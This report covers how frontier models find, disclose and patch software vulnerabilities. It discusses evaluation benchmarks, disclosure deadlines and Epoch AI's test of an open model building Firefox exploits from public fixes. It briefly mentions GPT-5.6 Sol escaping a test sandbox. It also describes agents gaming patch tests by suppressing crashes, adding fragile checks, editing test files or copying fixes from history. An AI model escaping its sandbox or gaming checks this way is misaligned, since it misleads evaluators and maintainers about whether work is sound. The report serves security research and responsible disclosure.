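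Scores also depend on the software tested. When Simecek and colleagues gave models extra background on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C. The same model would therefore score much higher on web applications than on C libraries. Schneier on Security says models do best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. Results on such software may not carry over to medical devices or industrial control systems.

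A search that finds little is also hard to interpret. According to flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, a sharply critical blog post, an organisation ran Mythos Preview on the data-transfer tool curl and reported five confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The four wrong reports count against the model or the people who checked its output. Finding only one real vulnerability is weaker evidence of the model's ability to discover them, because curl is among the most heavily examined C programs and may have had few left to find.

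An evaluator also cannot repeat an open search exactly, because maintainers fix the flaws it finds. If GPT-5 had searched a year after GPT-4.1, maintainers might already have fixed the four flaws that both models found. GPT-5's count would then have been 18 instead of 22, with no difference in its ability.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular built FrontierCyber to keep real software in the test while holding the other conditions constant. Its targets include phones, routers, databases and common software libraries, with their normal defences where the test setup allows. The company doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. It fixes three things for each task:

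- The environment is the system under attack, including its version and settings.
- The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file.
- The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

The environment contains a hidden flag that a model can obtain only by achieving the objective, so Irregular can verify a success without knowing a solution in advance. The test is also stricter than a search for bugs, because a real flaw doesn't solve the task if it is in code that the installed system never runs or that an attacker can't reach.

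Because the tasks have no known solution, Irregular has to predict how hard each one is. It considers the programming language, how thoroughly experts have already examined the code, the access the model starts with, the strength of the defences and the number of steps an attack would probably need. It then rates the task Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares these ratings with what the models achieved. Because any single rating may be wrong, it draws conclusions from the whole set of tasks.

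Irregular also records partial progress, separately from full solutions. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are on the phone, so a model that attacks through the browser and mentions that name has probably got past a barrier. Experts review cases that an automatic check can't settle. Partial results help distinguish between weaker models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved no tasks, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it inspected source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour in ways relevant to real research.

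Real systems change, so Irregular puts a date on each version of the benchmark and calls that version a snapshot. It compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time, because someone may publish a flaw between runs.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this rule is necessary. In its first assessment, the model solved 19 of 197 tasks (9.6%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a later snapshot Sol solved 34 of 226 tasks (15.0%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38.1%). Comparing Astra's score with Sol's first result would suggest a fourfold improvement, but on the same snapshot Astra solved about two and a half times as many tasks as Sol. That is still a gap of 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the tasks are independent.

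| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulty of the tasks only partly matched the results. Neither model solved an Elite task, as expected, but Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain some of this if a band contains few tasks. Until the bands predict success more reliably, comparing two models' overall results is more informative than saying that one has reached the Hard level.

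A model can solve a task without discovering a new flaw. Some tasks use old software versions with known flaws, which Irregular labels separately, but the total of 86 doesn't distinguish them from discoveries. Even on a task that used current software, GPT-5.6 Sol's escape from the sandbox began with a public fix. Some tasks also lack normal defences. GPT-6 Astra used a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape.

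The fixed conditions allow comparisons that an open search can't support. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and concluded that these finds did not mark a new level of ability. A list of Sol's discoveries alone could easily have given that impression. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. The flaw was in the latest release at the time of the test, so the database's users were exposed to it.

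## Reporting the vulnerabilities that an evaluation finds

When an agent finds a flaw in software that people use, the evaluator has to tell the maintainers. Coordinated disclosure developed around researchers who found a few flaws at a time. An evaluation can find hundreds, many of them duplicates or harmless, and the evaluator may want to keep using the real ones as tests.

### From a crash to a report

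Suppose an evaluator has planted a flaw in a copy of Larkpic, the invented picture library, and an agent finds a different one, which makes the program crash when it reads a picture with a malformed colour table. The evaluator first tests the picture on current, unaltered versions of the library. If only her copy crashes, she has nothing to report. The mid-2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires this step. Linux developers won't process a report that names no affected versions, because many reports describe bugs they have already fixed. They also require a reproducer, such as a short script that triggers the bug.

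Next she removes duplicates, because several agents may have reached the same faulty line with different pictures, as happened in *CyberGym*. She also searches the public record for earlier reports, but she can't see other people's private ones, so some duplicates will get through. According to Tom's Hardware, Linux maintainers have spent time sorting such duplicates and directing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier.

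To rate severity, she asks what an attacker could do on a normally configured system. The Larkpic crash might let a stranger take over a phone, or it might only close the program. Evaluators can easily overrate a flaw because test setups often lack the usual defences. The kernel documentation reserves the private security list for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, and says that most bugs sent there are ordinary. It also says that AI-written reports tend to include made-up theoretical consequences, so she should describe only what she has verified.

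A person then checks the report. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before OpenAI reports it. Someone on the evaluator's team must also understand the flaw well enough to discuss it, because the Linux security team may abandon a report if the sender can't answer questions.

Finding the right contact matters because reporting a flaw to some channels sets a deadline for making it public. Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux with other software, share a private mailing list for flaws that are about to become public. The list's embargo, the period in which a flaw is kept secret, runs from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel team's embargo, normally up to seven days, starts only when a fix is ready. An evaluator who writes to both on the first day could therefore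 have to publish before anyone has written a fix. The kernel team asks reporters to contact the distributions only after the maintainers have accepted a fix.

For most projects, the evaluator can follow the published reporting procedure. OpenAI prefers to use a vendor's security address or GitHub's private reporting feature, and avoids public issue trackers. The report should state the affected versions, how to reproduce the flaw and what an attacker gains, and include a tested fix if possible. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the report is also labeled to show that AI found the flaw. The evaluator and the maintainers then agree on a publication date. If nobody answers, she can contact an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, which may have other contacts.

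### Soft Serve and QuickJS

The three zero-days that Irregular found while making its tests more realistic went through this process. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code. CVE-2025-64494 let an attacker insert control codes into text that a user's terminal would execute. CVE-2025-64522 let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The third, CVE-2025-63998, was in the JavaScript engine QuickJS, which could keep using memory after releasing it.

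Irregular reported all three flaws and worked with the maintainers, who released fixes immediately. Its account doesn't date the discoveries, reports or fixes. The identifiers are from 2025, and the account describes another discovery, from May 2025, as six months old, so the fixes were out by about November. Without these dates, outsiders can't tell whether Irregular reported the flaws at once or first ran more models on them. An evaluator could make this clear by publishing the dates of discovery, report, fix and disclosure for each flaw.

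### How many reports people can check

Three flaws are easy to handle one by one. Anthropic's models find far more than its reviewers can check. The company's public dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
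| Reported directly, without the firms' check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

At least 28,000 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Another 4,100 or so had passed the review but had not been reported to maintainers through that process, though some of these may duplicate other people's reports. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they lack the capacity to report.

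The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Maintainers would probably accept fewer, because the figure includes bugs already reported and bugs they don't intend to fix. The firms review the most severe findings first, so the rest may contain more false alarms. The 3,225 direct reports, 63% of the total, did not get the same independent check, although some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

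Because the queue is so long, the model's own severity ratings help determine which flaws people look at first. In April, Carlini and colleagues compared those ratings with expert contractors' ratings on 198 reports. The two matched in 89% of cases and were within one level of each other in 98%.

This agreement is good, but it may overstate how well the model rates severity. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers, and if most of a sample is "high", a model that always answers "high" will usually be right. Agreement also means less if reviewers see the model's rating before they choose their own. Even a small error rate matters in a long queue. If 2% of 28,000 ratings were wrong by more than one level, that would be 560 flaws, and a critical flaw rated "low" would wait longest in the queue.

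More reviewers would not remove the limit, because maintainers have to read the reports too. Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before it sends them many findings. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt from this pacing. Pacing protects maintainers from overload, but it delays reports of confirmed flaws. Disclosure deadlines don't limit that delay, because they start only when a flaw is reported.

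### Deadlines

Anthropic and Google, two of the best-known finders of vulnerabilities, announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the company's 90-day limit for reports made from 1 January 2027. Google's Project Zero set out its schedule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The operating system distributions' limit, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, is the shortest.

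| Policy | Longest normal embargo | What happens after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports until 31 December 2026 | 90 days | Full technical details 45 days later |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | Full technical details 30 days later |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Publication usually needs the vendor's consent |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | Details still appear on the deadline, even if the fix came early |
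| Openwall (distributions' list) | 14 days, preferably under 7 | A public fix normally ends the embargo |

The distributions' 14 days are for preparing updates, ideally after a fix has been written, while Anthropic's and Project Zero's limits include the time needed to write the fix. Anthropic may add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in 12 years. Both normally allow only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

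OpenAI can publish a vulnerability without the vendor's consent, for example if the vendor doesn't respond or doesn't act diligently enough. Having no fixed deadline helps maintainers when a flaw is hard to fix. But a vendor that wants more time has no date to plan around, and users can't tell when a delay has become too long.

Anthropic says it made the change because models can now help write fixes and because a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company says it is seeing more rediscoveries but publishes no figures. Silvanovich (2026) adds in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero no longer has time to negotiate over each vulnerability, because it now finds several a week in software where it once found a few a year. Under the new rule, nobody has to agree on whether a flaw is fixed before the details come out.

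The vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that companies might fix a minor bug with a close deadline before a worse bug that had no close deadline, or stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible. In response, Project Zero phased in the change over more than a year.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity changes the harm an attacker can do but not the chance that the attacker finds the flaw. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for the worst flaws. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce expected harm, since each extra day of exposure adds more expected harm when a flaw is severe. Project Zero has less need to vary its deadline by severity, because it reports only flaws of substantial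 severity.

An organization that sets a written disclosure deadline also has to keep it. Soon after Anthropic launched its dashboard, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that high- and critical-severity findings had also gone unpublished past 90 days, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

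### OpenAI's plan for flaws that affect many products

Some flaws are hard to handle with one report to one maintainer. PHP is a programming language that runs websites across the internet, and many companies distribute it or build on it. In 2026, the security firm Calif found a serious PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The response took two months. OpenAI used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

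1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users get early warning. A distributor can adapt the fix to older versions, and a security company can prepare filters to block attacks.
3. The group informs governments. For PHP, these included the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several White House offices.
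4. Once the fix and publication plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell first about a vulnerability. The plan suggests that they consider how many people an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the information secret. Each organisation gets only the information it needs to do its job, which might be signs of an attack to look for or, in some cases, a working exploit.

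Each organisation added to the group makes a leak more likely. If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance that risk against the benefits of early warning, and how long the whole process should take. Two months would be too long under Anthropic's new standard limits or Project Zero's 30-day rule for 2028, unless the finder made an exception. The group would reconsider its dates if the flaw leaked, attackers exploited it or a public fix revealed it.

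### How often others find the same flaw

The risk of a long embargo depends on whether anyone else finds the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens among human researchers. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 privately held zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put the figure at 15% to 20%.

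If a share *a* of flaws is rediscovered in a year, at a steady rate, the share rediscovered in *d* days is

1 − (1 − *a*)^(*d*/365).

At RAND's rate, someone else would find 1.4% of the flaws during a 90-day embargo, or 5.4% if the yearly rate were 20%.

Models seem to overlap much more. In *CyberGym*'s open search, GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%. The two models also came from the same company and searched the same programs, whereas an outsider would first have to choose the program. Irregular similarly found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered. The older GPT-4.1, however, found only four of the 22 flaws that GPT-5 found. A flaw found by an older model is therefore more likely to be rediscovered than one that only the newest model can find.

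Maintainers report the same pattern outside tests. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the public mailing list oss-security, Lang (2026) said that colleagues at the software company Red Hat were receiving duplicate reports from independent groups using language models, all within the embargo. The Linux developer Willy Tarreau described up to three reports of one kernel bug in two days. These accounts don't give a rate, because maintainers notice duplicates but have no comparable list of flaws that only one person found. But at the 2017 rates, three reports in two days would be very unlikely unless something had led the reporters to the same code.

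### Is a flaw found by a model already public?

The oss-security discussion began on 28 April 2026, when Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, asked whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could find such flaws just as easily.

Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that maintainers should treat a flaw found by a model as already public, because a model that can find it for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for an attacker. Tarreau went further and argued that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed while the maintainers wait. By this account, an attacker doesn't need the best model either, because a determined person can run a small model several times and help it dig deeper.

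Stanley also gave reasons unrelated to attackers for making reports public from the start. The volunteers and staff handling private reports were so overloaded that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. Many more people could help if the reports were public.

Others defended embargoes. Dahlman distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer and one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman also argued that publishing doesn't reduce the repair work, and that treating every report as an emergency would interrupt maintainers and slow them down. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that somebody can find any flaw with enough time and money, so the mere possibility of rediscovery doesn't make a flaw public.

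The two sides also disagreed about whether AI services might leak embargoed reports. Bachmeyer considered an embargo broken once anyone used a cloud model to work on the flaw. Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid the provider from training on such material, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model anyway. Dahlman also thought training took too long to threaten a 14-day or even a 90-day embargo. This delay makes it unlikely that a new model will be contaminated during the embargo, but it doesn't prevent someone from reading the provider's logs.

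Gutmann reported that Claude gave at least partly different findings each time it received the same request, and wasn't sure whether that made things better or worse. Suppose a single run finds a given flaw with probability *q*. If other people make *N* independent runs on the same program, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If a flaw turns up in 30% of runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs by other people will find it. If it turns up in one run in a thousand, the chance is less than 10% in a hundred runs and 63% in a thousand. Bachmeyer's rule fits the first flaw, while Dahlman's objection fits the second. Most people who report a bug know only that they found it. An evaluator has often run several models many times on the same program, so it can count how many runs found the flaw and better judge which case applies.

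Linux adopted a rule close to Bachmeyer's. In May, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, proposed making every security bug found by AI public. Tarreau replied in the mailing-list thread *Documentation* (2026) that the reasoning was "99.9% true" but asked for an exception for researchers who had guided the model through unusual work, while conceding that most reporters would wrongly believe they qualified. By mid-2026, the kernel documentation required anyone who had used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers often found the same bug on the same day. Reporters were still supposed to keep the reproducer private and send it only if a maintainer asked.

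A later revision kept the rule. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that the guide for Linux 7.4 includes rules for AI-found bugs. Rudra (2026) says in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that those bugs go through the public process with no embargo. According to Coopersmith, the maintainers of several programs that run the internet's address system were among those who had reached similar views. By contrast, Fox (2026) of Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI shouldn't displace a process based on human judgement and trust.

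Tarreau described fixing flaws openly but without mentioning security. Yves-Alexis Perez, whose objection appears in a reply by the Linux maintainer Greg KH, warned that distributors then miss important fixes because nobody tells them which changes matter. Stanley's compromise was to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with shared AI services during any that remained.

Under the kernel rule, an evaluator cannot choose between a private and a public report, and a description of the flaw can be online within a day of its discovery, long before a fix.

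### May an evaluator hold back a flaw to protect a test?

The evaluator who knows about the Larkpic flaw could avoid all this by not reporting it for a while. Whether that delay is acceptable depends partly on how much it would help the test, and it would help less than it may seem.

A private report puts nothing on the public web, so the evaluator can keep a copy of the vulnerable version and go on testing models on it offline throughout the embargo. Even after publication, the flaw remains a valid test for models that have already been trained. Suppose she reports the flaw on 1 March and the fix commit appears on 10 April. She can still test any model with a reliable training cutoff before 10 April, however late she runs the test. If she delays the report by 30 days and the maintainers work at the same speed, the fix appears on 10 May. The delay adds only models with cutoffs between those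 two dates, and there may be none. To keep the flaw valid as a test for models trained a year later, she would have to delay the report by about a year.

The best argument for a short delay in reporting applies when a test is already running. If the fix appears after three of five models have been tested, the last two may find it, as GPT-5.6 Sol found a fix merged 55 minutes before its test began. Running tests offline prevents this, but some need a live service or a phone that connects to its maker. The results may also inform the release of a model that millions of people will use. A delay of a few days adds little risk if rediscovery is rare. At the 2017 rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a week is between 0.1% and 0.4%. Confirmed flaws already wait more than a week for reviewers.

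The main argument against any delay in reporting is that Larkpic's users bear the risk without knowing about it or agreeing to it, while the evaluator gets the benefit. The low estimates of rediscovery also date from before models could search for flaws. If the model under test is about to be released, thousands of people may soon be able to repeat its search, and each day of delay leaves the maintainers less time to fix the flaw before then.

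Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because every test on a hosted model leaves a copy of the flaw in the provider's logs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a report was delayed. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a dated hash commitment for each finding it plans to report, then adding the discovery date once it has told the maintainer. Anyone who follows these entries can then estimate how long Anthropic took to report a finding.

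None of the four disclosure policies lists protecting a test as a reason to wait. Anthropic aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible. Openwall forbids members of the distributions' list from using embargoed information for anything except protecting their users, so an evaluator who learned of a flaw from the list could not turn it into a test.

The arguments against delaying a report are stronger, mainly because an evaluator can report a flaw and still test existing models on it. The evaluator may reasonably finish verifying the flaw before writing to the maintainers. Waiting a few more days to complete a test is defensible only if the flaw is minor, few runs found it and nothing suggests that attackers know about it. Someone outside the testing team should approve that wait, under a time limit set before the test begins. GPT-5.6 Sol found a flaw in a widely used database server that,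 according to Irregular, let an attacker with a read-only account run operating-system commands. An evaluator should report a flaw that serious as soon as a person has confirmed it, even if that ends the test early.

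## Getting a fix written, checked and installed

A report protects nobody until someone has written, checked and released a fix and users have installed it. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues explained that this was largely because people had to check the findings before Anthropic reported them. Most of the thousands of findings Anthropic has since reported also remain unfixed.

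### The backlog

Anthropic's November dashboard lists 629 fixes, which is under 2% of its 37,966 candidates but about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported. The second percentage is a fairer measure of maintainers' progress, since they can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the 5,087 findings were spread over 680 projects, an average of seven to eight each.

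VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, because it counts only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, so the ledger probably omits many fixes. VulnCheck reports that the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. That comparison is less reliable because the ledger is updated irregularly. Over the same period, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, and some of those flaws may already have been fixed after other people reported them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) agrees with part of VulnCheck's criticism but says another part misreads the figures. It adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model on their own software, and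 that the flaws they quietly fix never appear in the ledger.

The data-transfer tool curl shows how much work a batch of reports creates. Its maintainers had signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects and sends the findings without human review. On 5 November, one automated email brought 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of the 45:

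| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The other suggested fixes were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so another project might have confirmed more than five vulnerabilities.

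Serious flaws can take longer to fix. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Project Zero figures showing that security vendors took 52 days on average in 2021, more than the 30 or 45 days that Anthropic will allow from January. Anthropic accepts that some fixes won't meet those limits, for example when the flaw is in critical infrastructure or the repair requires a change to a technical standard. Where possible, it sends a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports, but maintainers still have to check that the patch works.

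### Checking a fix

Suppose a model has written a fix for a crash in Larkpic, the invented picture library, caused by a malformed colour table. The evaluator first runs the proof of concept on the old and repaired versions, and it should crash only the old one. She repeats the run several times in case the crash is intermittent. She then tries variants, such as colour tables with other defects and pictures that reach the same code by a different route. Finally, she checks that ordinary pictures still open and look right, and runs the project's own tests, because a fix could stop the crash by rejecting every picture with a colour table.

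A bug in PHP shows why the last step matters. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two fixes for a crash in a function that produces a range of values. PHP's developers corrected how the function recognises text. A more defensive fix returns an error whenever an input has an unexpected type. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive fix also rejects a number combined with a digit written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a test that the developers added with their own fix caught the difference.

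Le and colleagues collected tests of this kind for 112 old bugs in 84 projects and ran three generations of Claude models on them. Shen and colleagues used 213 tasks in C and C++ and generated their own tests. Their fuzzer started from the original proof of concept and produced a median of 33 more crashing inputs per flaw. They also compared each program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

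| Study and agent | Stops the original crash | Passes the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues, Atlantis, the AI Cyber Challenge winner | 92.0% | 48.4% |

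About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the original crash failed the developers' tests. A benchmark that checks only for the crash would count those failed patches as successes. Across the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested, relying on that check alone inflated the score by a factor of 1.83 on average.

Agents often fix the code where a program crashes instead of the code that caused the crash. For example, the compiler in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, mishandled long argument lists, which caused a crash later, when the compiled code ran. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, but the compiler still produced faulty code, and other functions that read arguments remained vulnerable.

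The gap may be smaller on typical flaws. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose repair lies away from the crash, which makes this shortcut more likely to fail. Failing a developer's test also doesn't prove that a flaw is still there, since the defensive PHP fix did stop the crash. And models are improving at more than suppressing crashes. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points, while the rate for stopping the crash rose by about 12. Le and colleagues, who report these figures, mistakenly write that the first rate is rising much more slowly than the second.

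The test setup can also change the score. Telling the agent how to build and test the program raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, a difference of only five bugs out of 25. In another case, an agent wrote a correct fix and then edited the same test file that the developers had changed. The developers' test could no longer be added, so the grading program recorded a failure. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that all five agent benchmarks Le's team reviewed left at least one such problem unsolved.

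### The 1Password study

The password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on newer and more complicated flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six flaws that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each had an official fix that changed several files, functions or routes through the code. The researchers picked recent flaws so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

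The models either wrote a patch in a single attempt, revised it with the help of an automatic check, or explored freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how accurate and complete the information was. Both models then graded each patch, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. Runs in which a model had looked up the official fix didn't count towards the success rate.

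A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. The results were worse than the researchers' prediction that the models would leave the flaw in place or add a new one more than 30% of the time. Many patches blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause.

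Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter a program, add flaws or hide them than to fix them. Six flaws are too few to support this general claim, especially as the researchers selected them for their complexity. Running many attempts on each flaw gives a better estimate for those six but doesn't show how models do on simpler ones. Models also did some of the grading, and they may miss the same subtle errors as the model that wrote the patch. The study does show that an evaluator shouldn't send a model's patch to a maintainer just because the proof of concept has stopped working.

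### The fix as an answer key

Benchmarks that ask a model to trigger a known flaw often use the maintainers' fix to grade the answer. In CyberGym, a proof of concept counts only if it crashes the software before the fix but not after. ExploitBench grades some steps in a similar way. This method works only if the fix is complete.

Suppose Larkpic's fix of 20 April checks the length of captions in still pictures but not in animated ones. An agent that makes an animated picture with an overlong caption has found the original flaw, but it gets no credit because the picture crashes both the old version and the fixed one. A fix commit that changes too much causes the opposite error. If the same commit also removed support for an old picture format, a picture that triggered an unrelated flaw in that format would crash only the old version, and the agent would wrongly get credit for finding the caption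 flaw.

Some of the inputs that agents produced for *CyberGym* still worked after the official fix, which exposed 18 incomplete historical patches according to the paper's abstract, or 17 according to its introduction. Losing credit on all 18 tasks would lower an agent's score by only 1.2 percentage points, because the benchmark has 1,507 tasks. But the agents found these patches by accident, so there may be more. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, two incomplete fixes could lower an agent's score by five points.

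An evaluator who stores the submitted inputs can regrade them once the maintainers have completed a fix. Shen and colleagues instead inspected every fix by hand before using it. They discarded tasks whose official fix did not address the cause of the flaw, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

When a test asks a model to repair a known flaw, the model may remember the published fix. Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches for the flaws in SEC-bench resembled the developers' own, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. About 25% were nearly identical. When the models saw only the faulty code and its immediate surroundings, the figure was 11%. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps a model recall more of what it has memorised. But an agent with the whole project can also test its work and follow the project's conventions, which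 would bring its patch closer to the developers' without recall. Many flaws also have an obvious one-line repair, so the 25% may overstate how often agents relied on memory.

Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of the same project and rewrote the code around it, so that a patch the model remembered would not work. This let them build five times as many tasks as the 40 C flaws that experts wrote by hand for the AI Cyber Challenge.

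Removing later commits from the project's history doesn't always stop an agent from finding the answer. Le and colleagues saw one agent search the history for the fix for an earlier, similar bug and copy it almost line for line.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. During that time, attackers can read the fix to work out what was wrong, while most users still run the vulnerable version. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. Few people then had access to a model that strong.

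By October, a model that anyone can download could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes the source code of its security fixes before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release date. Epoch AI then told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and it worked without further help.

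For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM 5.3 built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes, so the six successes are not six independent tests. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. Attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better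 models or prompts.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next weekly release, fixes would be public for an average of three and a half days before they shipped. About five in seven would be public for longer than the 48 hours that GLM 5.3 had. Users then need time to install the update.

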